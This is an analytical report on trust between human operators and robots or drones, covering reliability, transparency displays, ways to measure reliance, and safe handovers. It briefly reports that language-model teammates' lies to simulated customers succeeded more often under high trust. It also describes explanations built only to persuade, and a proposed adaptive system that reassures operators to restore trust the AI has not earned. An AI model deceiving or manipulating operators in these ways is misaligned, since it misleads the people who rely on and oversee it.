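Designers with a limited budget may have to choose between making a machine more reliable and making it more transparent, or easier to understand. Kalluri used a simulation without human participants to compare how each affects trust. In the main scenarios, five simulated people worked with five robots for about 33 simulated hours, and each person's trust score, from 0 to 100, changed with the robots' successes, failures and messages. When Kalluri varied one setting at a time, reliability explained 35% of the variation in trust and transparency explained 17%. When four settings varied together, the shares were 17% and 8%. Reliability's share was about twice transparency's both times, though such shares depend on how widely the programmer varies each setting.

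Reliability also explained 93% of the variation in task success when varied alone, compared with 3% for transparency. That result largely follows from the model's design, which uses a robot's reliability to set its chance of success.

Kalluri checked the model against human data by comparing its correlations with those in the meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. Four of the eight, including those for reliability and transparency, fell within the published ranges. But Kalluri had already used the same meta-analysis to set how fast trust rose and fell in the model, so this was not an independent test. Kalluri also did not compare the simulated changes in trust over time with those of any real team.

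Some results suggest the model is wrong about how trust changes. Kalluri programmed failures to count 1.5 times as much as successes. With robots that succeeded 30% of the time, total losses of trust should therefore have been about 3.5 times the gains. The losses were only about half the gains, so the simulated people must have gained much of their trust from something other than the robots' results, probably the robots' messages.

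In two of Kalluri's scenarios, average trust rose more with the more reliable robots. It rose from 20 to 38 with robots that were 90% reliable, and from 70 to 73 with robots that were 40% reliable. Kalluri also warns of dangerous overtrust in the scenario with the less reliable robots, but trust ended higher there because it started higher.

The meta-analysis is better evidence than the simulation because it combines the results of experiments on people. Trust correlated at 0.60 with a robot's performance and at 0.45 with its other attributes, including transparency. That supports putting reliability first if the aim is to raise trust, but it doesn't show whether reliability or transparency makes people rely on a machine at the right moments.

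### When to pay for more reliability

The earlier formula for team accuracy, *h* + *a*(*m* − *h*), can be used to roughly compare improving reliability with building trust. Making the machine more accurate helps only when people accept its advice, so each extra point of machine accuracy adds *a* points to the team's accuracy. Persuading people to accept more advice helps only if the machine is more accurate than they are, and the gain is proportional to the difference, *m* − *h*. The table compares two possible improvements for an operator who is right 75% of the time when working alone.

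| Machine's accuracy | Advice accepted | Team's gain if the machine improves by 3 points | Team's gain if acceptance rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 20% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 78% | 50% | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

Improving reliability is more useful when the machine is barely more accurate than the operator. Building trust is more useful when the machine is much more accurate but people ignore it, and harmful when the machine is less accurate than the operator. The table relies on the formula's assumption that people accept good and bad advice equally often. If they can tell the two apart, extra acceptance may be more or less valuable than the table shows.

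For warning systems, cutting false alarms can serve both mission objectives and operator trust, because people respond faster to alarms they believe. Raising the alarm's threshold is an easy way to do this, but it causes more misses. Where a miss could kill someone, designers need better sensors, which can reduce both kinds of error.

Once operators have mostly stopped watching, money may be better spent on practice at taking over than on further reliability. The improved scout fails on 2% of outings, and its operator catches three failures in ten. If engineers halve the failure rate but the operator then catches only one in ten, the team loses 0.9% of outings. If practice instead raises the operator's catch rate to six in ten, the team loses 0.8%. Practice can't help when a person has no time to take over, as in the last seconds before an F-16 hits the ground, so in such cases the money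 should go to reliability.

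## Does transparency lead people to rely on a machine when they should?

A reliable machine still makes mistakes, and its operator can stop them only by telling bad decisions from good ones. Designers try to make this easier through transparency, which means showing people what the machine is doing, why, what it expects to happen and how sure it is. In several experiments, transparency helped people reject wrong advice. But some explanations make people agree with a machine more often, whether or not it is right.

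### What a machine can show

The US Army's model of transparency divides this information into three levels. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapted the model from a theory that people keep track of a situation by noticing what is around them, working out what it means and predicting what will happen next. The table shows a message that a drone searching for an enemy radar could send at each level.

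| Level | What the operator learns | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing | "Moving to the north side of the ridge to search for the radar." |
| 2 | Why | "The north side gives a clear view. The south side is within range of a missile site." |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | "The search should take four minutes, with a 70% chance of finding the radar. The missile site may have moved." |

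A display can convey this information through graphics as well as text. In one design that Chen, Procci and colleagues describe, a map shows vehicles that would arrive sooner as larger icons and vehicles better equipped for the task as more solid ones. An operator can then quickly see why the software chose a distant vehicle over the nearest one.

The researchers suggest that a display may need to show only levels 1 and 3 when the operator is short of time. They don't expect transparency to always raise trust, because an operator who can see that a machine is unreliable should trust it less. A display should be judged by whether it helps operators accept more of the machine's right advice and reject more of its wrong advice.

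### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct several unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants chose between them based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and equipment, and on messages about the commander's intent.

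*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the results of using three displays. The first showed only the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
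|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Decision time and reported workload did not differ between the displays. The reasons helped people recognise both good and bad plans. Stating the uncertainty made almost no further difference when the plan was right, but it helped a lot when it was wrong, perhaps because it showed people which part to question.

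Whether this checking helps the team depends on how reliable the agent is. If its recommendation is right 80% of the time, someone who always accepted it would also be right 80% of the time. At the rates in the table, people shown only the plan would do worse than that, choosing correctly 72% of the time. People also shown the agent's reasons would choose correctly 83% of the time, and those shown both its reasons and its uncertainty would do so 87% of the time.

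Even with the fullest display, checking the agent's plans would lower accuracy once the agent was right more than about 88% of the time, unless people also became less likely to reject good plans. Checking could still be worthwhile if accepting a bad plan did much more harm than rejecting a good one.

In this experiment, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the supporting information was always accurate. In the field, a faulty sensor could corrupt both, and operators would then see a convincing reason for a bad plan.

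Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that helped people defend a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. Earlier results, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), suggested that showing uncertainty improved performance but made the interface seem less usable. According to Bhaskara, people accepted right advice most often when the display showed reasons, predictions and uncertainty, and least often when it left out predictions and uncertainty. The researchers did not report the statistics needed to rule out chance. Still, a designer who asked people which display they preferred might remove the information that helped them most.

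Trust ratings are no better a guide to whether people rely on a machine when they should. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people trusted the agent's decisions more when they saw the fullest display than when they saw only the plan. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding information about uncertainty did not raise trust any further.

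### A detail that undid the benefit

Wright and colleagues (2016) studied how people respond to wrong advice when they have other work to do. According to Bhaskara, participants guided a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles through a simulated city while answering messages from command and watching for threats. An agent sometimes recommended changing the route. One version of the agent gave only the recommendation, another added a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also showed when the agent had received that information.

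People accepted wrong recommendations less often when they also saw the reasons for them. Adding the time of the report largely undid this benefit. The versions did not differ in how often people rejected right recommendations.

People given only the time of a report may have had more to work out, because fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared. By contrast, the statements of uncertainty in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues described the possible problem directly. A drone's display should therefore show the warning "the missile site may have moved" instead of only the age of the sighting.

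People found the version that best protected them from wrong advice the least usable. They also trusted it less than the version with the time of the report, although the evidence for this difference is weak. Given the choice, they would probably have picked a display that protected them less well.

Bhaskara also reviewed a route-planning experiment in which more information had mixed effects. Participants saved fuel when the display gave reasons, but they saved less when it also gave predictions. With either display, they spent longer at each checkpoint than with basic information alone.

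### How much does transparency help overall?

Reviews disagree about the benefits of transparency. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) combined the results of earlier experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists it among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

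These findings are compatible, because failing to establish an average benefit doesn't show that there is none. Researchers also use "transparency" for very different displays, so a designer can learn little about any one display from an average across them. In the experiments above, the fullest display added a statement of uncertainty in one case and the time of a report in another.

Combining experiments that use the same task reduces this problem. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled their group's experiments on choosing between unmanned vehicles. Overall, more transparency made people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. It also made decisions faster, lowered perceived workload and raised trust. In their two newest experiments, however, they found faster decisions but no gain in accuracy.

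In their task, the software recommends one of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and it is wrong on one mission in five. A map shows conditions that affect each vehicle, such as rain. In the more transparent version, a graph also shows which conditions the software included and how much each one counted. If there is rain on a vehicle's route but no rain symbol on the graph, the software has not accounted for it. The graph can expose this mistake, but only to people who take the trouble to compare it with the map.

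### Explanations that only persuade

Some explanations give people nothing to check but still make them more likely to agree. Designers can detect this by subtracting the share of wrong advice people accept from the share of right advice they accept. An explanation that only persuades raises both shares without widening the gap. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the gap was 31 percentage points when people saw only the plan, 54 when they also saw the reasons, and 70 when they saw the plan, reasons, and uncertainty.

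Average accuracy can rise even as people get worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a more confident voice raises acceptance of a machine's right advice from 76% to 90%, and of its wrong advice from 45% to 65%. The gap shrinks from 31 points to 25. But if the machine is right 95% of the time, the team's accuracy still rises from 75% to 87%, because there is much more right advice to accept. In 100 decisions, people reject right advice about 13 fewer times and accept wrong advice about one more time. The confident voice therefore does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is over 13 times as bad as rejecting right advice, as it could be with a weapon.

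The uninformative explanations in the evacuation experiment by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues are a clear case of persuasion. A later experiment, in Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman's *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), is harder to judge. In it, 72 people worked with a virtual robot on simulated search and rescue. Explanations increased reliance on the robot, with no evidence of higher workload. When the person and robot depended heavily on each other, people also understood the situation better with an explaining robot than with a silent one. Some of the extra reliance may have been justified, but we can't tell how much from a measure of total reliance.

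Experiments with unmanned vehicles have also found that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with the machine. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) notes that transparency usually helps people use automation more accurately, but that some studies found no benefit, and others found that this bias made people less accurate.

Showing a machine's confidence can make people reject more of its advice, both right and wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people rejected more wrong advice when the system's confidence was low than when it was high, but they also rejected more right advice and took longer to decide. The confidence information had no net benefit. A low score gives people a reason to doubt the advice but, unlike a warning about fog, doesn't show them which part to check.

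The recommendation itself can also discourage people from checking the system's information. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose unmanned vehicles both with and without recommendations. They chose faster and more accurately with recommendations, but were worse at judging whether the system's information was correct. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

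Removing recommendations would therefore make people more alert to errors but less accurate overall. A designer could instead show the information a few seconds before the recommendation, so people start to form their own view. Gegoff and colleagues did not test this delay.

Language-model teammates could make persuasion a bigger problem because they can justify a bad recommendation as fluently as a good one. In the experiment with simulated customers described earlier, the models' lies succeeded much more often when the customer's trust was high. An operator should therefore be able to check a language model's reasons against something the model did not write, such as a map or a sensor reading.

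### Too much for a pilot to read

Checking takes attention, which a pilot directing several drones may not have. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) reported that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the US Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. He warned that connecting drones to everything else could mean "drowning people in the data". He wanted controls more like those of a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

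Proposals have called for each crewed aircraft to direct between three and eight drones. If each drone sends a message every 30 seconds and each message takes three seconds to read, reading would take up 18 seconds of every minute with three drones. With eight, it would take up 48 seconds, leaving little time to fly the aircraft.

In the experiments where transparency did not raise workload, participants worked at computers, usually judged one recommendation at a time and were not flying an aircraft, so those results do not necessarily conflict with this one. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes a test closer to a pilot's problem. People had either 25 or 12 seconds before deciding whether to accept advice about an unmanned vehicle. More transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. People with less time were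 less accurate and reported more workload.

Simpler displays take less time to read, but they can hide the reasons or uncertainty that would have exposed a mistake. Color can show uncertainty without adding text. Chen, Procci and colleagues describe a study by Rovira and colleagues in which a display used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each piece of information behind a recommendation was. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people with this display than among people without it.

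### Displays that adapt to the operator

A display could also show more detail only when the operator needs it, most simply by letting the operator choose. When Tatasciore and colleagues tried this, participants chose the more detailed display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a wrong decision would lose them more money. Their use of the advice was no more accurate than with a fixed display. People may not notice when they need help, especially if wrong advice makes a hard mission look easy.

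Prompts haven't worked either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a system that detected inappropriate trust prompted people to take their time and check the display carefully. This general instruction didn't tell people where the error might be, and it didn't improve accuracy, although a more transparent display did.

Software could instead estimate the operator's state and adjust the display automatically. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose estimating trust, workload and stress from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements. An overloaded operator would get a short summary, and one who could not predict the machine's behavior would get an explanation of it. This is still a concept, and no participants have tested it.

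One of its rules shows the danger of making trust the goal. When the AI performs badly, the system may offer reassuring explanations to restore trust, even though the operator has good reason to trust it less.

A safer system would adapt to workload but always show warnings that could change the decision. If the operator seemed to accept everything, it would display the machine's uncertainty more prominently. Designers could begin with a simpler rule, such as sending fewer, more relevant messages when time is short. One version of Verhagen and colleagues' robot did this without needing an estimate of trust.

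### Using the display to fly closer to the limit

A display that shows what a machine can safely do may also encourage people to use more of its safety margin, as test pilots might do with the F-16's arrowheads. Suppose a drone loses its radio link beyond a certain distance, and operators who can't see the limit stay 10 kilometres inside it. A display then marks the limit on the map, but the line may be up to 3 kilometres too near or too far, with every error in that range equally likely. Operators who now stop 1 kilometre short of the line will lose the link about one time in three.

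The display still helps them, because the drone can search a larger area, but they mistakenly treat an estimate as exact. The vehicle-management experiments could not detect this, because participants chose between plans and did not decide how close to a limit to go.

Chen, Procci and colleagues recommend considering ranges instead of single numerical probabilities, and a range would help here too. The map could show a band 3 kilometres wide on either side of the line, with a warning at its inner edge. The designer should also compare how close operators fly to the limit before and after they receive the display. If operators use up most of the old margin, the designer has to decide whether the larger search area is worth the extra lost links.

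### What to show when time is short

The best time to explain a machine's general reasoning is before anyone has to act on it. Pilots can learn on the ground that a drone will leave formation to avoid a missile, and what tends to make it mistake other things for missiles. The display then needs to show only what is different during a particular flight.

Just before an action, the operator needs to know what the machine will do, what it expects to happen, and which uncertainty is most likely to change the decision. For the drone avoiding a missile, the message could be "Breaking left. Back in formation in 20 seconds. Missile not confirmed." This mostly follows the Army researchers' suggestion of levels 1 and 3, though Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested it. A short reason may still be worth adding when a move is unexpected, since adding one in the riverbed experiment raised the robot's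 ratings without measurably increasing workload. If the operator has no time to respond, the machine should act within limits agreed beforehand instead of asking for approval.

During the action, the display should show whether the action is going as expected and how to stop it. New messages should appear only when something has changed enough to affect the operator's decision. For example, if the drone will take 60 seconds to return instead of 20, the pilot may need to cover the gap, but an update that the drone is still turning left only takes up attention.

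The full explanation can wait until the operator has time to read it. It should compare what the machine predicted with what happened, and show what information the machine used and anything it missed. The operator needs this even after successes. If the drone avoided a missile that was never there and the pilot isn't told, the false alarm will look like proof that the drone can be trusted.

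## How can a team measure and adjust trust around a mission?

A team has to infer an operator's trust in a machine from what the operator says and does, or from signals such as eye movements. It then has to decide whether that trust is too low or too high for the next task.

### What each measure misses

The four questions that Zahedi and Sreedharan asked after every round came from a questionnaire by Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines. People rated how well they could predict the robot's behavior, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. Each answer ran from 0 to 10, and the trust score was the average divided by 10.

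That average can hide the rating a commander most needs. If an operator gives the scout 9 for predictability, 9 for doing its job, 2 for coping with similar situations and 6 overall, the trust score is 0.65, the same as if the operator had given two 6s and two 7s. But an operator with the first set of ratings may be happy with the scout on today's route and unwilling to send it onto new ground.

Schaefer's 2016 scale is longer and asks people to estimate how much of the time a robot will meet particular criteria. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), it has 40 questions, or 14 in a shorter version, and suits comparisons before and after people work with a robot. It takes too long to use during a mission. Williams and colleagues gave the shorter version before each session, then had people report rises and falls in trust as they worked. Their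 simulation paused whenever 45 seconds passed without a report, which would be unacceptable on a patrol. Asking people only at the end avoids the interruption but relies on memory.

Behavior is easier to record in the field. Software can log how often an operator accepts advice, takes over or checks the machine's work. But trust is only one cause of these actions. Kohn and colleagues note that workload also affects them, and a bored operator may check the scout constantly. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* found that the link between trust ratings and behavior varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help, and their stated trust in the chatbot differed substantially from their use of it.

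Eye tracking can show how much operators monitor a machine without interrupting them, and people tend to look at a machine less when they trust it more. But it doesn't show why they look. An operator may stare at the scout's camera feed because they distrust its driving, or because they are watching the road for the patrol. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking mainly as a supplement to other measures. They advise against using heart rate and skin conductance as main measures until researchers have validated them further, and consider brain measurements largely experimental.

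### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a machine recommends one of two options in each of 100 decisions and is right 80 times. Two operators each accept 80 recommendations.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 68 |

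With only two options, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer, so Operator A is correct 72 + 12 = 84 times and Operator B 64 + 4 = 68 times. Operator B accepts 80% of both right and wrong recommendations, and would do as well by rejecting one in five at random. Both operators accept the same number of recommendations overall, so a log of acceptances alone would not distinguish them.

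Researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three ways to define excessive reliance, and the first two fail to identify Operator B as over-reliant. The first is accepting advice more often than the machine is right, but both operators accept 80% of the advice from a machine that is right 80% of the time. The second is accepting wrong advice more often than right advice, but Operator B accepts both equally often.

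The third definition compares how operators respond to wrong advice when they would have been right alone with how they respond to right advice when they would have been wrong. To use it, the team needs each operator's own answer before the advice appears. Suppose both operators start with the right answer in 61 of the 80 cases where the machine is right and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong, and neither abandons an answer that the machine shares. Operator A then gives up a right answer for a wrong one in 2 of 14 cases and corrects a wrong answer in 11 of 19. Operator B gives up a right answer in 10 of 14 cases and corrects a wrong one in only 3 of 19, so B switches to the machine's answer mostly when that answer is wrong.

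*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them collected people's own answers before showing them advice. A drone pilot can't stop to record an answer in combat, but a squadron could use this method in a simulator. The results might overstate how well pilots would judge advice in combat, because committing to an answer first may make people think harder about the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies also tested novices, so a squadron's own crews may not behave the same way.

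### Is the team better than the person or the machine alone?

In the example, each operator would be right 61 + 14 = 75 times without the machine. With the machine, Operator A is right 84 times, which is more than either the operator or the machine would manage alone. Operator B is right 68 times with the machine, so both Operator B and the machine would do better alone.

If Operator B managed only 60 alone, the machine would look helpful because the team reached 68. But the team would still be 12 points worse than the machine by itself. A trial that compares operators only with and without the machine would not reveal this.

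Real teams often show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, compared new evidence with their 2024 meta-analysis, measuring differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary. In 2024, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. In the 2026 update, which draws on 420 papers and covers only generative AI, the gain over people alone was 0.53 and the shortfall against the better of the two was 0.35.

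The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because only 171 of the update's 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Results varied so much between experiments that the average can't predict how one drone team will perform. The shortfall is still a good reason to test the machine alone, where that is safe, before assuming a person in the loop improves its decisions.

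People may do badly in these experiments partly because they never find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each decision. Among results with AI explanations, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than their better member without this feedback and 0.30 better with it, though the true difference with feedback could have been zero. None of the studies varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments may explain the change. A team could test the idea inexpensively by telling operators after each training run whether they were right to accept or stop the scout.

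### Why one setting will not suit every operator

The same robot performance record can affect people's trust differently. In the 2022 experiment by Bhat and colleagues, 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone and rated their trust after each one. The researchers sorted the participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed predictably with the drone's results. "Disbelievers" kept their trust low. "Oscillators" changed theirs quickly and unpredictably, and reported more frustration than the first group.

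*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same patterns among 130 people, in groups of 91, 25 and 14, who used a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Participants also had to keep a drifting circle on target and could not see the detector's photographs while doing so. Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the largest group. The extra checking did not clearly improve their detection score, but it lowered their tracking score from about 695 to 562 out of 1,000.

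Chung and Yang used the same kind of running totals as the protective-gear simulation. By their group averages, one failure counted about 15 times as much as one success among disbelievers, but slightly less than one success in the largest group. If the detector stayed right 70% of the time, trust would eventually approach 0.73 in the largest group and 0.13 among disbelievers. This calculation is rough because it treats each group's average as if it described one person.

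A scout that began taking unexpected shortcuts after ten successes might suit most operators but still alarm a disbeliever. If its designer delayed the shortcuts until disbelievers were ready for them, everyone else would lose time. The number of successes would be a poor guide to an oscillator's trust.

Personality tests do not yet solve this. Chung and Yang predicted people's groups from seven traits with 70% accuracy, which is no better than assuming everyone belonged to the largest group. It seems better to start everyone on the same cautious setting and adjust it after watching each operator in more than one training session. Some of the models that Williams and colleagues fitted to a person's first session predicted that person's second session badly, apparently because the person reacted differently the next time.

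### Enough trust for the task

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes keeping trust sufficient for the task instead of as high as possible. The amount needed changes during a mission. An operator may trust a slow rover enough to let it map an empty building alone, but not enough to let it drive among civilians.

Before the mission, the team surveys its members' trust in the robot and briefs them on how it makes decisions and where it may fail. The team also plans for variable autonomy, in which control shifts between person and machine during the mission. Members agree on who is responsible for what and which conditions should trigger a shift.

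During the mission, the robot estimates its teammates' trust from signs such as more frequent takeovers, closer monitoring or fewer delegated tasks. If trust is too low for the next task, the robot can try to raise it, for example by explaining its actions. If people trust the robot more than its ability warrants, it can warn them of its limits. The team can also reduce the trust a task requires by giving a person more control. For example, an operator who steers the rover past a crowd has to trust its brakes and camera but doesn't have to rely on its judgement about people.

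After the mission, the team compares the robot's estimates with what people did and simulates what might have happened if the robot had acted differently. The debrief is also the best time to count good and bad acceptances, because the team often learns only then whether the robot was right.

The framework has a gap if a team uses trust alone to decide how much freedom a robot gets. An operator could trust a faulty drone enough to let it fly near civilians. Webb and Hunt allow for lowering trust in such cases, but the drone can warn the operator only if it detects the fault. For each task, the plan should therefore require both that the robot has passed the testing that military rules already mandate and that the operator trusts it enough to let it work.

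### Watching a building or helping a civilian

Webb and Hunt give the example of a robot watching a target building when a civilian needs help to leave the area. They argue that the robot should refer the decision to a person.

Suppose the scout is watching the building's only door for the patrol when an injured civilian appears nearby. The scout could lead the civilian to safety in four minutes, but nobody would see who left the building during that time. The scout may be able to do either job well, and its operator may trust its driving completely. But someone has to weigh the civilian's safety against the patrol's, and good driving is not a reason to trust the scout with that choice.

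The scout could send a picture with the message "Injured civilian at the east wall. Four minutes to lead out. Door unwatched until I return." The operator may know something the scout doesn't, such as that another camera covers the door or that a medic is a minute away. Once the operator decides, the scout can carry out the decision by itself, which leaves the operator with much less work than if they also had to drive it.

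But asking takes time. If the scout must leave within 30 seconds to reach the civilian in time, and the operator needs 40 seconds to look at the picture and decide, waiting for an answer has the same effect as choosing the building. The same happens if the radio fails. A commander therefore has to decide before the mission what the scout should do if no answer comes in time. The commander might tell it to help the civilian unless the patrol is already moving towards the door. The scout then acts on a person's judgement, though the commander made it without seeing the actual situation.

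### Teams that have only just formed

Much of this preparation is impossible when firefighters or soldiers first meet a robot in an emergency. Such teams need what researchers call swift trust, which is provisional and based on things like certification or experience with the organisation that supplied the robot. Webb and Hunt suggest that each field could adopt a standard plan for sharing control, so that people would know the rules even when working with an unfamiliar robot.

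Trust based on a system's reputation can be misplaced, as it was with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, so even a new team needs a five-minute demonstration that includes something the robot does badly.

Webb and Hunt also hope to detect changes in trust from the way people move. In their group's 2024 experiment, 22 people each worked with two rovers in a test area of about 200 square metres, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communications with the robots. One participant said afterwards, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust correlated with how closely people moved in step with the robot they used most. This method needs no questionnaire or skin sensor, but it needs accurate tracking. The correlation can't show whether losing trust changed how people moved or moving out of step lowered their trust.

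### How much of the framework has evidence behind it?

Webb and Hunt offer an outline, and they have not tested it as a whole. The evidence for its parts is uneven.

The West Point experiment showed that briefings can influence some people's reliance. Webb and Hunt also cite a 2023 experiment in which information about a chatbot changed how trustworthy people thought it was. A flattering briefing could therefore also raise trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it.

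Some evidence also supports acting on an estimate of trust, but the grocery-shelf experiment involved only a simple simulated task with one robot and one person. Williams and colleagues estimated trust but left acting on the estimate for future work. Methods for repairing trust after an error have had mixed results.

### When the trust estimate is wrong

A robot that wrongly infers that its operator distrusts it will explain too much or hand back work unnecessarily. Suppose trust falls too low on 10 missions in 100, and the robot's estimate is correct 80% of the time, both when trust has fallen too low and when it hasn't. The robot will detect 8 of the 10 falls and raise 18 false alarms on the other 90 missions. More than two thirds of the handovers it makes in response will be unnecessary, and operators may come to treat them as nuisance activations.

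The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An operator too busy to watch the scout looks much like one who trusts it, so the scout might make more decisions alone when nobody is checking them. Trust estimates would be especially unreliable for oscillators. In Chung and Yang's experiment, predictions of their trust were typically off by about 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale, roughly four times the error for the largest group.

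Webb and Hunt's method could also make a mistaken estimate look better supported than it is. They suggest that if one teammate trusts a second, and the second trusts a third, software could infer that the first probably trusts the third and use that inference in later estimates. If all these estimates came from the same misread event, the software would be counting that event more than once.

A wrong estimate does little harm if it affects only how much the scout explains. The estimate should never override the fixed list of decisions that the scout must refer to its operator.

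### Is a handover under pressure safe?

Handing control to a person reduces the trust a task requires only if that person is ready to take over. Kohn and colleagues report that people with high trust can respond more slowly when they need to step in, though the evidence is mixed. People also have difficulty coping when highly automated systems fail. A planned handover raises a similar concern because it also requires a person to understand a situation the machine had been managing.

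A machine often runs into its hardest problems when its operator is busiest. Suppose a small drone is flying at 10 metres a second towards people 100 metres away when its route becomes uncertain. It will reach them in 10 seconds. An operator who is already watching needs six seconds to understand the problem and steer, but one who is talking on the radio needs 12, which is too late.

Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, suggest that a machine should estimate whether its human teammate can and will do a task before assigning it. They planned an experiment on people's willingness but had no results yet. Skill and willingness are also not enough if the operator has no hands free.

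It is safer for the machine to gain time before it asks for help. The small drone can stop and hover, and the scout can brake. A jet can't stop, but it can climb to an agreed height and hold a steady course. Auto GCAS already works this way, returning control only after the pull-up.

A squadron can measure how much time its pilots need to take over from a drone. In a simulator, instructors could trigger handovers without warning while pilots were busy with other work, and record how long each pilot took to make a correct decision. If nearly all of them managed it within 15 seconds, a drone that could give only five seconds' warning should carry out its agreed safe manoeuvre first and then hand over.
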